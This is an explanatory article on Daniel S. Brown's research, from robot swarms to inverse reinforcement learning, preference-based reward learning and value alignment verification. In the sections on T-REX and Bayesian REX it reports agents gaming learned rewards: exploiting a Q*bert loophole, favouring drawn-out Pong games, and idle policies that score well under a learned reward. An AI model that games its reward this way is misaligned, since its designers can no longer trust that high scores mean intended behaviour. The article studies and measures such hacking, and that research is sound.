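# Daniel S. Brown: a research career from robot swarms to reward learning

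## Robot swarms at Brigham Young University and the Air Force Research Laboratory, 2011 to 2016

Daniel S. Brown is a computer scientist at the University of Utah who studies how robots and other AI systems can infer what people want from them. He earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Brigham Young University (BYU) in 2011 and a master's in computer science there in 2013, then worked as a research scientist at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) in Rome, New York. According to his curriculum vitae, he finished a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2020, spent the next two years as a postdoctoral scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, and became an assistant professor at Utah in 2022.

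A *policy* is the rule by which a robot or other agent chooses its action in each situation. A *reward function* scores states or actions, and engineers build the agent to maximize its total score. For a delivery robot, the function might add points for reaching the right door and subtract them for bumping into people. Because good reward functions are hard to write by hand, researchers developed *reward learning*, which means inferring the function from human input. A common input is a *demonstration*, a recorded example of a person or agent performing the task. Reward learning became Brown's main subject with his dissertation, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

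Brown began with robot swarms, large groups of simple robots whose collective behaviour arises from local rules. His master's adviser at BYU, Michael Goodrich, wanted to know how one person could direct such a group. One person cannot steer a hundred robots individually, because attention, time and radio bandwidth are limited. Goodrich compared the problem to management in BYU News' *Using Nature to Nurture Robots*: "In any organization, I can't have 37 people who directly report to me." Handing control to one or two leader robots avoids this problem, but the whole group then depends on those leaders not breaking down. In his master's thesis, *Toward Scalable Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* (2013), Brown aimed to avoid both problems.

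### A swarm with two stable patterns

The swarm model came from earlier work with Sean Kerman, another of Goodrich's students. In *Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors* (2014), Brown, Kerman and Goodrich simulated 100 robots that move across a plane at constant speed and control only how sharply they turn, much as a fixed-wing drone does.

Ten times a second, each robot looks for neighbours. It sees another robot at distance *d* with probability 1/*d* (or with certainty if *d* is below 1), a rough stand-in for noisy, short-range sensors. It then computes three arrows:

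- Repulsion points away from visible robots within 1 unit and grows as the gap closes.
- Orientation is the average heading of the robot itself and the visible robots within a larger radius, $R_o$.
- Attraction points towards the visible robots at any distance.

The robot adds the arrows and turns towards their sum, faster when it has further to turn:

$$u_i = u_i^{r} + u_i^{o} + u_i^{a}, \qquad \dot\theta_i = k\,(\mathrm{angle}(u_i) - \theta_i)$$

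Here $\theta_i$ is the robot's heading, and $k$, set to 0.5, controls how quickly it turns. The robots have no map and don't send each other messages.

From random starting positions the group settles into one of two patterns. In a *flock* all the robots head the same way, which suits travel or search. In a *torus* they circle a roughly stationary centre, which suits watching a site. Both patterns are attractors, meaning that the group returns to them after a small disturbance. For the flock, Brown and Goodrich's group had a partial argument. With the orientation rule alone, the equation reduces approximately to

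$$\dot\theta_i = \frac{k}{n_i+1}\sum_j(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

where $n_i$ counts the robot's neighbours. Each robot keeps closing the gap between its own heading and theirs, and mathematicians already knew that such a system converges to a common heading when the links between neighbours connect the whole group. In the swarm those links flicker at random, and there the evidence is simulation.

Stability makes the swarm manageable. An operator can start a flock moving, attend to something else, and expect to find it still flocking later. The operator also has to think about only two states, instead of 100 positions and headings.

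The pattern a swarm forms depends on the orientation radius. Brown and colleagues ran 100 simulations at each value they tried between 0 and 30. Small radii gave toruses, large ones gave flocks, and near 8 each formed about half the time. They fixed the radius there, which let the swarm form either pattern without any robot being reprogrammed. A hard enough push could move the swarm from one pattern to the other.

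### Pushing the swarm through some of its members

The operator influences the swarm through *stakeholders*, robots that respond to the operator as well as to their neighbours. The operator places a waypoint, and a priority between 0 and 1 determines how much weight a stakeholder gives it. The waypoint can replace part of either the attraction arrow or the orientation arrow in the robot's calculation, and this choice mattered a good deal.

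Brown and colleagues tested both methods with 10 to 100 stakeholders and ten priority settings, running ten trials of each combination. In each trial, the swarm had 25 seconds to settle, followed by 200 seconds of steering and 50 seconds without steering to test whether the new pattern lasted.

Steering by attraction turned a flock into a torus when there were enough stakeholders and the priority was high enough. At the maximum priority with many stakeholders, however, the robots circled the waypoint in a clump instead of spreading into a ring, and they went back to flocking when released. Steering by orientation made stakeholders circle in opposite directions, which risked head-on collisions, and the torus formed properly only after the steering ended.

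For turning a torus into a flock, orientation was the better method. Attraction did produce a flock, but the stakeholders pulled ahead and stretched it, and it usually curled back into a torus when the operator let go. (A later paper by the group reverses this pairing in its discussion. Its own results agree with the 2014 ones.)

Switching the swarm's behaviour still took many stakeholders, and more as the swarm grew. The proposed remedy was *quorum sensing*, borrowed from biology, where some organisms change behaviour only when enough of their neighbours have. An ordinary robot counts the stakeholders it can see. If the count exceeds a threshold *Q*, the robot aligns with and moves towards the stakeholders alone. Otherwise it ignores them. With *Q* at 0, so that a single visible stakeholder was enough, the number of stakeholders needed for a reliable switch stayed roughly constant as the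 swarm grew from 100 to 400 robots, whereas without quorum sensing it rose steeply.

That responsiveness could also let a few broken or hijacked robots switch the swarm's behavior. Raising *Q* from 0 towards 6 made switches less likely for a given number of stakeholders, so a designer can choose how many failures the swarm should tolerate. But the scaling result used the most vulnerable setting, and the protection result used swarms of 100, so the experiments don't show how few commanded robots could steer a large swarm with a high threshold. The operator also has to choose *Q* before the mission, which Brown and his coauthors acknowledge is a concession, since they had hoped to avoid broadcasting settings to every robot.

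None of this work involved human participants or physical robots. A fixed waypoint took the place of the operator, and Brown, Kerman and Goodrich called for user studies.

### Recognising a pattern from a few robots

An operator who can reach only some of the robots may also see only some of them. Brown and Goodrich (2014), in *Limited Bandwidth Recognition of Collective Behaviors in Bio-Inspired Swarms*, asked how few observations would be needed to distinguish a flock from a torus. They used each robot's turning rate and number of neighbours, which it can report without knowing its own location. Robots in a torus keep turning, and they have fewer neighbours because the ring has a hole in it. In swarms of 200, robots had an average of about 19 neighbours in a torus and 47 in a flock.

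A naive Bayes classifier, which treats the observations as independent, then picked the most likely pattern. Accuracy was very high once the pattern had settled, even with reports from a single robot, but extremely poor five seconds into a run. Newly forming flocks are long and thin, so their members have few neighbours and the classifier misclassified them as toruses. Accuracy also dropped on the biologist Iain Couzin's well-known model of animal groups, in which the torus has no large hole.

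Brown returned to this weakness at AFRL with Berger and Seversky. In *Classifying Swarm Behavior via Compressive Subspace Learning* (2016), they rated the earlier classifier's accuracy on unsettled swarms as low to moderate and dropped its hand-picked features. They instead learned a small set of basic motions for each behaviour from recorded velocities, then classified a new swarm by which set best reproduced its movement. This method outperformed previous ones when only a few robots were visible. Their data included simulations and real schools of 30 to 300 fish.

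### How many flocks can one person manage?

*Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*, a 2016 user study by Brown, Goodrich and colleagues, proposed two regularities that they expected to hold across many kinds of swarm. One is that people perceive and manage a swarm through its collective state, such as "flock" or "torus", rather than through its individual members. The other is a trade-off between *span*, the number of robots a person observes or influences, and *persistence*, the time the person spends doing it. For example, watching 20% of a swarm for two time steps reveals its pattern about as well as watching 2% for twenty.

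The case for the perception claim is indirect, because the authors never directly measured how people perceive a swarm. If the claim is true, stable patterns should exist, and people should be able to identify them, switch between them and adjust them. The authors gathered evidence for each of these consequences and acknowledged that confirming them does not prove the claim.

Their new test was to predict *fan-out*, here the number of flocks that one person can manage at once:

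$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{observation time}} + 1$$

Neglect time is how long a flock stays on course unattended. Interaction time is how long the operator takes to correct the flock's course, and observation time is how long the operator takes to find out where it is heading. While one flock drifts, the operator can attend to others, and the "+ 1" counts the drifting flock.

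Each quantity came from a separate measurement. Eight people steered flocks of 100 robots through turns of 10 to 80 degrees. Lines fitted to their times gave 5.26 seconds for a 5-degree correction with 70 stakeholders, and 11.33 seconds with 40. (Five degrees lies outside the range of turns they made, so both figures are extrapolations.) Simulations put observation time at 0.2 seconds with 20 visible robots and 7.2 seconds with 2. For neglect time, the authors modelled the flock's heading and its target as random walks, which gives

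$$\text{neglect time} = \frac{\pi\, e^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{flock}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{target}}^2)}$$

where *e* is the tolerated error in degrees and the two variances describe how fast the flock and the target wander. With a tolerance of 5 degrees, a flock variance of 1.707 and a slow target ($\sigma_{\text{target}}$ = 0.5771), neglect time is 19.25 seconds. In the easiest condition, interaction plus observation takes about 5.5 seconds. So fan-out is 19.25 / 5.5 + 1, or 4.5.

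Brown and colleagues recruited 34 people at BYU and analysed data from 33, excluding one who left survey questions blank. Each participant tried to keep four simulated flocks within 5 degrees of four wandering targets, but could view only one flock at a time. A flock counted as managed if it was on course for at least half of the scenario, excluding the first 56 seconds. The table's unrounded column gives the formula's results for the study's settings. Brown and colleagues rounded these values down to get their predictions.

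| Scenario | Robots steered / seen per flock | Target | Formula, unrounded | Prediction | Measured | Reported workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70 / 20 | slow | 4.5 | 4 | 2.93 | 220 |
| 2 | 70 / 20 | fast | 2.0 | 2 | 1.72 | 254 |
| 3 | 40 / 2 | slow | 2.0 | 2 | 1.48 | 286 |
| 4 | 40 / 2 | fast | 1.3 | 1 | 0.51 | 324 |

The formula ranked the scenarios correctly. Scenario 1 was the easiest, scenario 4 was the hardest, and the measured fan-out of scenarios 2 and 3 did not differ significantly. But its predictions were too high in every scenario. It could not have been right in scenario 4, because it never gives a value below 1 and the average participant kept only half a flock on course. Still, a person controlling 2.93 flocks is controlling nearly 300 simulated robots, too many for anyone to manage individually.

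The paper describes the model as coarse-grained and gives reasons for caution. People observe and steer at the same time, so adding the two times together is a simplification. The 5-degree tolerance was a subjective choice, and neglect time grows with the square of the tolerance, so allowing 10 degrees would quadruple it. The formula also omits the time spent deciding which flock to visit next, which may explain part of the shortfall.

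The cleanest comparison for span and persistence is between scenarios 1 and 3, which had the same slow targets. Cutting the number of robots that participants could steer and see halved the fan-out. Participants also rated scenario 3 as more work than scenario 2, even though they managed about as many flocks in each. This supports a trade-off in this one task but falls well short of establishing an invariant, and the authors report that their early attempts to formalize the idea mathematically were inconclusive.

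### What robots with one bit of vision can do

By 2014 Brown's papers listed his address as AFRL's Information Directorate in Rome, New York. Brown lists his subjects there as the classification and discovery of swarm behaviours, risk-sensitive physical search and multi-agent planning. The swarm work moved to much simpler machines, and Johnson and Brown (2015), in *Evolving and Controlling Perimeter, Rendezvous, and Foraging Behaviors*, studied robots with no computing power. They wrote a fitness function to score the collective behaviour they wanted, then ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the best-scoring controllers. According to Tech Briefs' *Evolving and Controlling Behaviors in a Computation-Free Robot Swarm*, the robots surrounded a target, and when the experimenters moved it, the swarm followed with no further command. In the rendezvous task, the robots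 were meant to gather at the target but circled it in every trial.

A fitness function has the same drawback as a reward function because somebody must decide beforehand which behaviour they want. In *Discovery and Exploration of Novel Swarm Behaviors given Limited Robot Capabilities*, Brown, Turner and colleagues (2016) asked which behaviours are possible with a given robot, without choosing a target behaviour first.

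Their robot had two wheels and one forward-facing sensor, which detected only whether another robot was in its line of sight. The controller was a neural network with four weights, so the policy was in effect four numbers, a speed for each wheel when the sensor was on and another for when it was off. Even so, there were far too many possible controllers to try them all, and it was hard to tell from the four numbers what thirty such robots would do together.

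The search program ran each controller on 30 simulated robots in a walled, frictionless square, 50 robot-widths across. It summarised the resulting behaviour in five measurements: average speed, how far the robots scattered, how much their distances from the centre varied, and two measures of rotation. It then scored the controller by its average distance, in those five measurements, from the 15 most similar behaviours found so far. This method, called *novelty search*, breeds the next generation from the controllers that behaved most unusually. Earlier researchers had used it to solve set tasks indirectly, and Brown and colleagues believed they were the first to use it purely for exploration.

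After 100 generations of 100 controllers the archive held 8,020 entries. The researchers compressed the five measurements to two dimensions, grouped the entries into clusters, and watched a representative of each. They identified five collective behaviours:

- *Cyclic pursuit*: the robots form an evenly spaced, revolving circle.
- *Aggregation*: they spiral into a single cluster.
- *Dispersal*: they spiral away from each other.
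- *Wall following*: they spread to the boundary and slide along it.
- *Milling*: they chase each other round without ever forming a perfect circle.

Other researchers had already obtained cyclic pursuit and aggregation from this kind of robot, but the other three behaviours were new for it. Milling is the most surprising of the three because it resembles the torus from the BYU model, in which each robot needed its neighbours' positions and headings. These robots milled using only one bit of information and no memory.

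The number of behaviours found depends partly on the clustering method. One method found all five, while another returned mostly variations on cyclic pursuit and missed milling. A person still had to decide which results counted as different, and Brown and colleagues accept that this judgement may never be fully objective. Wall following also depends partly on the frictionless walls, and the team did not test other arena sizes, other numbers of robots or physical robots. They suggested that combining human feedback with machine learning might be a better way to judge which behaviours are alike. Brown returned to the problem at Utah, where Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors*, set out to automate the discovery.

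## The doctorate at UT Austin, 2016 to 2020: learning rewards safely and from few demonstrations

For his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin, Brown moved from studying groups of robots to studying a single robot and the person teaching it. His supervisor was the roboticist Scott Niekum. They worked mainly on *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which is learning rewards from demonstrations by finding a reward function that explains the demonstrated behaviour.

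In his dissertation, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown (2020) criticized existing IRL algorithms for giving no practical assessment of safety, often needing many demonstrations and taking too much computation. He called an algorithm safe if it provides a measure of confidence in its own output. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, since such an algorithm may report that the robot's policy could be very bad. Much of the dissertation applies risk measures from finance, a subject Brown had encountered as an undergraduate.

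### Why demonstrations are ambiguous

Suppose a person shows a robot how to set a table by placing a vase in the middle. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) point out that this one demonstration fits both a person who wants the vase in the centre and a person who would be happy with it anywhere on the table.

Formally, IRL starts from a *Markov decision process* without its reward function. That leaves a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Brown's papers usually take the reward to be a weighted sum of features:

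$$R(s) = w^{T}\phi(s), \qquad V_R^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]$$

Here $\phi(s)$ lists the features of state *s*, such as whether a car is in a collision, and *w* holds their weights. The value $V_R^{\pi}$ is the expected total discounted reward of policy $\pi$. The task is to recover the demonstrator's weights.

Demonstrations alone can't determine these weights. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and doubling every weight leaves the best policy unchanged. Even without those trivial cases, a region of possible weights usually remains. If the demonstrator is optimal, each demonstrated action must be at least as good as every alternative, and each comparison gives one linear inequality on *w*. Any weights that satisfy all the inequalities are consistent with the demonstration.

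Machine teaching is the problem of finding the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches a task. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) reduced this problem to *set cover*. Their greedy algorithm adds demonstrations until together they supply all the necessary inequalities. One example in the paper is a grid of six cells with one grey cell and a goal in the corner. One route across white cells shows that grey is no better than white, but the two could still be equally bad. A route from the top right corner that avoids the grey cell rules that out, and carries as much information as the whole optimal policy.

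### Bounding what the robot might lose

A robot usually has to act before anyone has resolved the ambiguity. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, therefore keeps many candidate reward functions. It computes a *posterior distribution*, the probabilities assigned to the candidates after the human input has been seen. By Bayes' rule, $P(R\mid D)$ is proportional to $P(D\mid R)\,P(R)$, where *D* is the set of demonstrated state-action pairs and

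$$P(D\mid R) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{\,cQ_R^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\,cQ_R^*(s,b)}}$$

$Q_R^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward under *R* from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. The formula allows for mistakes but makes those that lose a lot of reward unlikely. The constant *c* represents trust in the demonstrator. At 0, the formula treats the actions as random, and as *c* grows, it treats them as closer to perfect. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling procedure, then draws reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability.

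Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used these samples to estimate how badly a policy might do. For each sampled reward function $R_i$ they computed the policy's loss against the best possible policy for that same function:

$$Z_i = V_{R_i}^{*} - V_{R_i}^{\pi}$$

They fixed the weights' absolute values to sum to 1, because otherwise rescaling the reward could make the loss any size. They then sorted the losses and reported a high quantile, the *value at risk*: a loss that is exceeded only with a small, chosen probability. For a level $\alpha$, such as 0.95, it is

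$$\nu_\alpha(Z) = \inf\{z : P(Z\le z)\ge\alpha\}$$

Suppose a robot's policy loses nothing under 90 of 100 sampled reward functions, 0.2 under six of them, and 1.5 under the other four. The average loss is only 0.072, and the 95th smallest loss is 0.2. But 100 samples locate the 95th percentile only roughly, so Brown and Niekum moved further up the list to get a 95% confidence bound. With *N* samples they took the loss at position

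$$k = \big\lceil N\alpha + 1.645\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac12\big\rceil$$

which here is the 99th, so the robot reports 1.5. With 10,000 samples in the same proportions, the position would be 9,536 and the bound would drop to 0.2.

Earlier bounds needed far more data. Brown and Niekum compared theirs with one by Syed and Schapire in 200 random 9-by-9 grids:

| Demonstrations | Average excess over true loss, 0.95 value at risk | Average excess, Syed and Schapire |
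| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The limit on the weights and the discount factor of 0.9 meant that no policy in these grids could lose more than 10, so the older bound was uninformative at all three sizes. It would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match the new bound's result from one. However, the new bound fell below the true loss in about 2% of cases, while the older one never did.

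In a driving simulator, the bound also ranked three policies correctly from one demonstration of safe driving. A policy that kept to the right lane and never crashed got a bound of 0.85, one that ignored other cars got 1.09, and one that tried to hit them got 2.44. A simpler method, which compared how often each feature occurred, put the safe policy last. The demonstrator had changed lanes at random, so by that measure staying in one lane differed more from the demonstration than hitting cars did.

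The guarantee depends on the model of the demonstrator. The 95% confidence covers only the error from drawing a finite number of samples, not errors in the features, the prior or *c*. When the demonstrator acted randomly 20% of the time and Brown and Niekum set *c* to 50, the bound often fell below the true loss. Values above 1 and up to 10 worked well, but the paper left open how to choose *c* for a particular person.

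A robot can also use value at risk to decide what to ask. Brown and colleagues computed it for each possible starting state, had the robot ask for the correct action where it was highest, and updated the posterior with the answer. The robot stops asking when the highest value at risk falls below a chosen threshold. Deciding when to stop was an early version of the demonstration-sufficiency problem that Brown studied at Utah. In simulated table-setting, these questions led to smaller placement errors than random ones. In a variant where the robot asked people to criticise its behaviour, it learned more per question with an earlier method based on information gain, but that method took 866 seconds to choose each question, compared with 0.01 seconds for the value-at-risk method.

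### T-REX: learning from a ranking

These methods were impractical for complex tasks because the computer had to work out the best policy for every candidate reward function. That is quick in a small grid but can take hours or days in a video game. The demonstrator's skill also limited what a robot could learn through IRL. IRL looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrator seem nearly optimal, so a robot with a poor teacher tends to learn poor behaviour.

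Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, addressed both problems by adding a ranking. Their algorithm, Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), takes a handful of demonstrations ordered from worst to best. The ranking breaks down into *pairwise preferences*, judgements that one of two behaviours is better than the other. Twelve demonstrations give 66 of them. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and adding these up over a demonstration $\tau$ gives a predicted return $\hat J(\tau)$. The probability that demonstration *j* is better than demonstration *i* is then

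$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat J(\tau_i)}+e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}$$

If the predicted returns are 2 and 1, the first demonstration is better with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 0.73. Training adjusts the network to make the given preferences as probable as possible. This is ordinary classification and doesn't require solving for a policy. Brown and colleagues compared short clips as well as whole demonstrations, which turned a few rankings into thousands of noisy training examples. They then held the reward function fixed and trained a policy on it once, by reinforcement learning.

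The policy can surpass the demonstrations because the network learns what improves from lower-ranked demonstrations to higher-ranked ones. In the game Breakout, better demonstrations knock out more bricks. A network that has learned to reward missing bricks will give an even higher score to a screen with fewer bricks than any demonstrator left. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved. But the ranking doesn't guarantee that a trend continues beyond the examples, or that the network has learned the right one. Brown later studied the second problem, known as reward misidentification, at Berkeley.

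For the main Atari tests, Brown and colleagues ranked 12 recordings of partly trained game-playing agents by their true scores. They hid the score and remaining lives from the network. In a second test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared the same recordings, and the majority of six answers decided each preference.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true score | Crowd preferences that were correct | T-REX, crowd preferences |
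| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games with true rankings and in five with crowd preferences. With true rankings, it also beat two standard imitation methods in every game except Hero, where one of them scored 2,167.

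These scores make the method look somewhat better than it is, because each is the best of three training runs and the demonstrators were weak players. Some of the successes had little to do with understanding the game. In Q\*bert the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, and the agent did well by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In Pong it came to prefer long games that neither side won clearly. The crowd results are also hard to predict from label accuracy, since 63% was enough in Beam Rider but 80% failed in Pong.

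T-REX had mixed results when it learned from recordings of human novices, again ranked by true score. It beat the best novice in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. But it scored 0 to the best novice's 2,600 in Montezuma's Revenge, and 551 to 1,360 in Ms Pacman. Like Hero, both games involve navigating a maze while balancing several goals.

The team also tested simulated robots that had to run forwards. From nine poor demonstrations of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the best of which covered a distance of 12.5, T-REX learned to cover 46.9. With 24 better demonstrations it reached 143.4, against 89.9 for the best of them and 199.1 for an agent trained on the true reward. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it failed with the better set of demonstrations, covering 7.3 when the best demonstration covered 54.6. (The robots' reward also included a hand-written penalty for effort, so T-REX did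 not learn all of it.)

### D-REX: rankings without a person

Ranking recordings by hand is tedious, and many existing recordings are unranked. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) generated rankings automatically. Their method, Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions, then records the policy playing with some of its actions replaced by random ones. The Atari tests used 20 recordings at each of five noise levels, with 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of actions replaced. D-REX assumes that more noise means worse play, ranks the recordings accordingly and passes them to T-REX.

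The paper also gave a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator. For rewards with weights of limited total size, it is enough that

$$V^{*} - V^{\text{demo}} > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy under the true reward. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how much the learned policy's feature counts differ from the best policy's, and $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, an error of 0.01 raises the required shortfall by 2. A worse demonstrator leaves more room for improvement, but small reward errors can cancel out this advantage. The condition explains when improvement is possible, but checking it on a real task requires knowing the true reward.

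D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. It scored 7,220 in Beam Rider, compared with 2,216 for the best demonstration, and 801 in Seaquest, compared with 720. It did worse only in Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. D-REX's very high score in Q\*bert came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. As with T-REX, Brown and colleagues reported the best of three runs.

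Performance fell almost steadily as noise increased in their tests, which supports the assumption behind D-REX for those tasks. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that the assumption may fail in more complex tasks. It also argues that because T-REX and D-REX fix the reward function before training the policy, the agent may reach states unlike any in the demonstrations, where the reward is unreliable.

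### Bayesian REX and reward hacking

T-REX dropped the safety half of the project. It produced a single reward function, with no indication of how many others would fit the ranking equally well. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) combined the two halves in Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX).

The algorithm samples from a posterior, as Bayesian IRL does, but judges each candidate by the pairwise preferences, so it doesn't have to solve for a policy. To speed up sampling further, Brown and colleagues trained a network to summarise each game screen in 64 features, then froze everything except the final layer of weights. The algorithm then computes the total features of each demonstration, $\Phi_\tau$, only once, and the predicted return for any new candidate with weights $w$ is $w^T\Phi_\tau$. It drew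 100,000 samples in about five minutes on an ordinary laptop. Standard Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours on a graphics processor to draw a single sample.

The same shortcut makes it cheap to evaluate a policy. After measuring its average features once, a computer can calculate its return under every sampled reward function. Brown and colleagues reported the mean and the 5th percentile. (This is value at risk again, now as a low return instead of a high loss.)

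They used it to look for *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward without doing what its designers intended. In Beam Rider, longer games usually score higher, so a learned reward function might reward merely staying alive. To test for this, they built a policy that did nothing until the emulator timed out after 99,994 steps. They ran a similar test in Breakout, with a policy that never released the ball.

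| Test | Policy | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | Partly trained agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, two more ranked examples | Trained on the most probable reward | 606.8 | 289.1 | 401 |
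| Breakout, two more ranked examples | Do nothing | −5.0 | −13.5 | 0 |

In Beam Rider the idle policy looked best by the mean, but the 5th percentile showed that it was risky. In Breakout, however, the 5th percentile made an excellent policy look far riskier than an idle one. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the preferences contained no evidence about whether hitting the upper bricks was good. A low percentile can therefore mean that a policy is unfamiliar rather than bad. Adding one recording of each policy, with the excellent one ranked best and the idle one worst, corrected the order. This is encouraging for a system that can ask a person, but somebody had to know which two policies to compare.

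Brown and colleagues state that the bounds are safe only if the learned features are good, the sampling has explored the posterior properly and the preferences are accurate. The older method, Bayesian IRL, was still clearly better than Bayesian REX in small grids with more than five optimal demonstrations and no ranking.

*Quanta Magazine* covered this line of work in January 2020. The pairwise formula is older than this work, and Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to train Atari agents from thousands of preferences collected during training. AI companies have since made preference-based reward learning a standard way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices to score answers, and the company trains the chatbot to give answers that score well.

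## The postdoc at UC Berkeley, 2020 to 2022: testing alignment and acting under uncertainty

Brown's doctoral work let a robot estimate how unsure it was about a person's wishes. At Berkeley he turned to what people and robots should do about that uncertainty. His mentors there were Anca Dragan, who studies how robots interact with people, and the roboticist Ken Goldberg. With Dragan he worked mostly on inferring human goals and preferences. With Goldberg he worked on grasping unfamiliar objects, handling fabric and deciding when a robot should call for help, as his University of Utah publication list shows. In a research statement from this period, *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust AI Systems*, Brown gave the idea behind both lines of work: "what qualifies as robust is ultimately determined by the human user."

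### A driving test for robots

T-REX and Bayesian REX can give a robot a reward function, but anyone about to rely on the robot still has to check whether it learned the right one. Watching it in every possible situation would take too long. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), Brown, Schneider, Dragan and Niekum looked for a short, fixed set of questions, like a driving test, that separates robots with acceptable values from the rest.

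"Values" here means a reward function. Let *R* be the person's reward function and $\pi'$ the robot's policy. The robot is $\epsilon$-value aligned in an environment if

$$V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi'}(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The left side is the loss that Brown had learned to bound in Austin, now measured from each state *s* using the person's reward function. Exact alignment means that $\epsilon$ is 0. This standard is strict because it covers every state, including ones that the robot would rarely reach. But the robot's reward function may differ from the person's, provided the robot's behaviour is just as good.

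Observed actions alone can't establish exact alignment. A robot that acts at random might choose well every time somebody checks, so a finite number of checks always leaves some chance of error. Brown and colleagues therefore assumed that the robot is *rational*, meaning it always picks an action that is best under its own reward function *R'*. They also assumed that *R* and *R'* are weighted sums of the same features. The robot is then exactly aligned if every policy that is best under *R'* is also best under *R*.

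To turn this into questions, take a state *s* in which action *a* is best for the person and action *b* is not. Let $\Phi^{(s,a)}$ be the total discounted features to expect if the robot takes *a* and then follows the person's best policy. The person's weights rank *a* above *b*, and the test requires the robot's weights *w'* to do the same:

$$w'^{T}\big(\Phi^{(s,a)} - \Phi^{(s,b)}\big) > 0$$

Each inequality rules out half of all possible weights. Brown and colleagues proved that a rational robot is exactly aligned if its weights satisfy the inequality in every state, for every pairing of a best action with a worse one. The inequality must be strict, because "≥" would also accept a robot with zero weights, which might do anything.

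Suppose that a courier robot's reward function has two features, speed and damage, and that its owner's weights are (1, −2). Two comparisons make up the test:

- A faster trip is better than a slower one with the same damage. The difference in features is (1, 0).
- Giving up one unit of speed to avoid one unit of damage is worthwhile. The difference is (−1, −1).

A robot with weights (1, −3) gets 1 on the first comparison and −1 + 3 = 2 on the second, so it passes. A robot with weights (1, −0.5) also gets 1 on the first, but −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 on the second. It fails because it would accept a unit of damage for a unit of speed.

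Many possible questions are redundant. A third comparison might check that the robot prefers less damage at the same speed. Its difference, (0, −1), is the sum of (1, 0) and (−1, −1), so any robot that passes the first two comparisons must pass this one. Brown and colleagues used linear programming to find such questions. They took out one inequality at a time and searched for weights that violated it but satisfied all the others. If no such weights existed, they dropped the question.

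A robot that passes the test is guaranteed to be aligned, but an aligned robot can still fail it. For example, if the owner likes two routes equally, a robot that always takes the first is aligned, but it fails the test if it ranks the second route below one that the owner dislikes.

A tester can work out the robot's weights without being told them, using the rewards that the robot assigns to at most *k* well-chosen states, where *k* is the number of features. The tester can also ask the robot which of two whole behaviours it prefers, and each answer gives one inequality directly.

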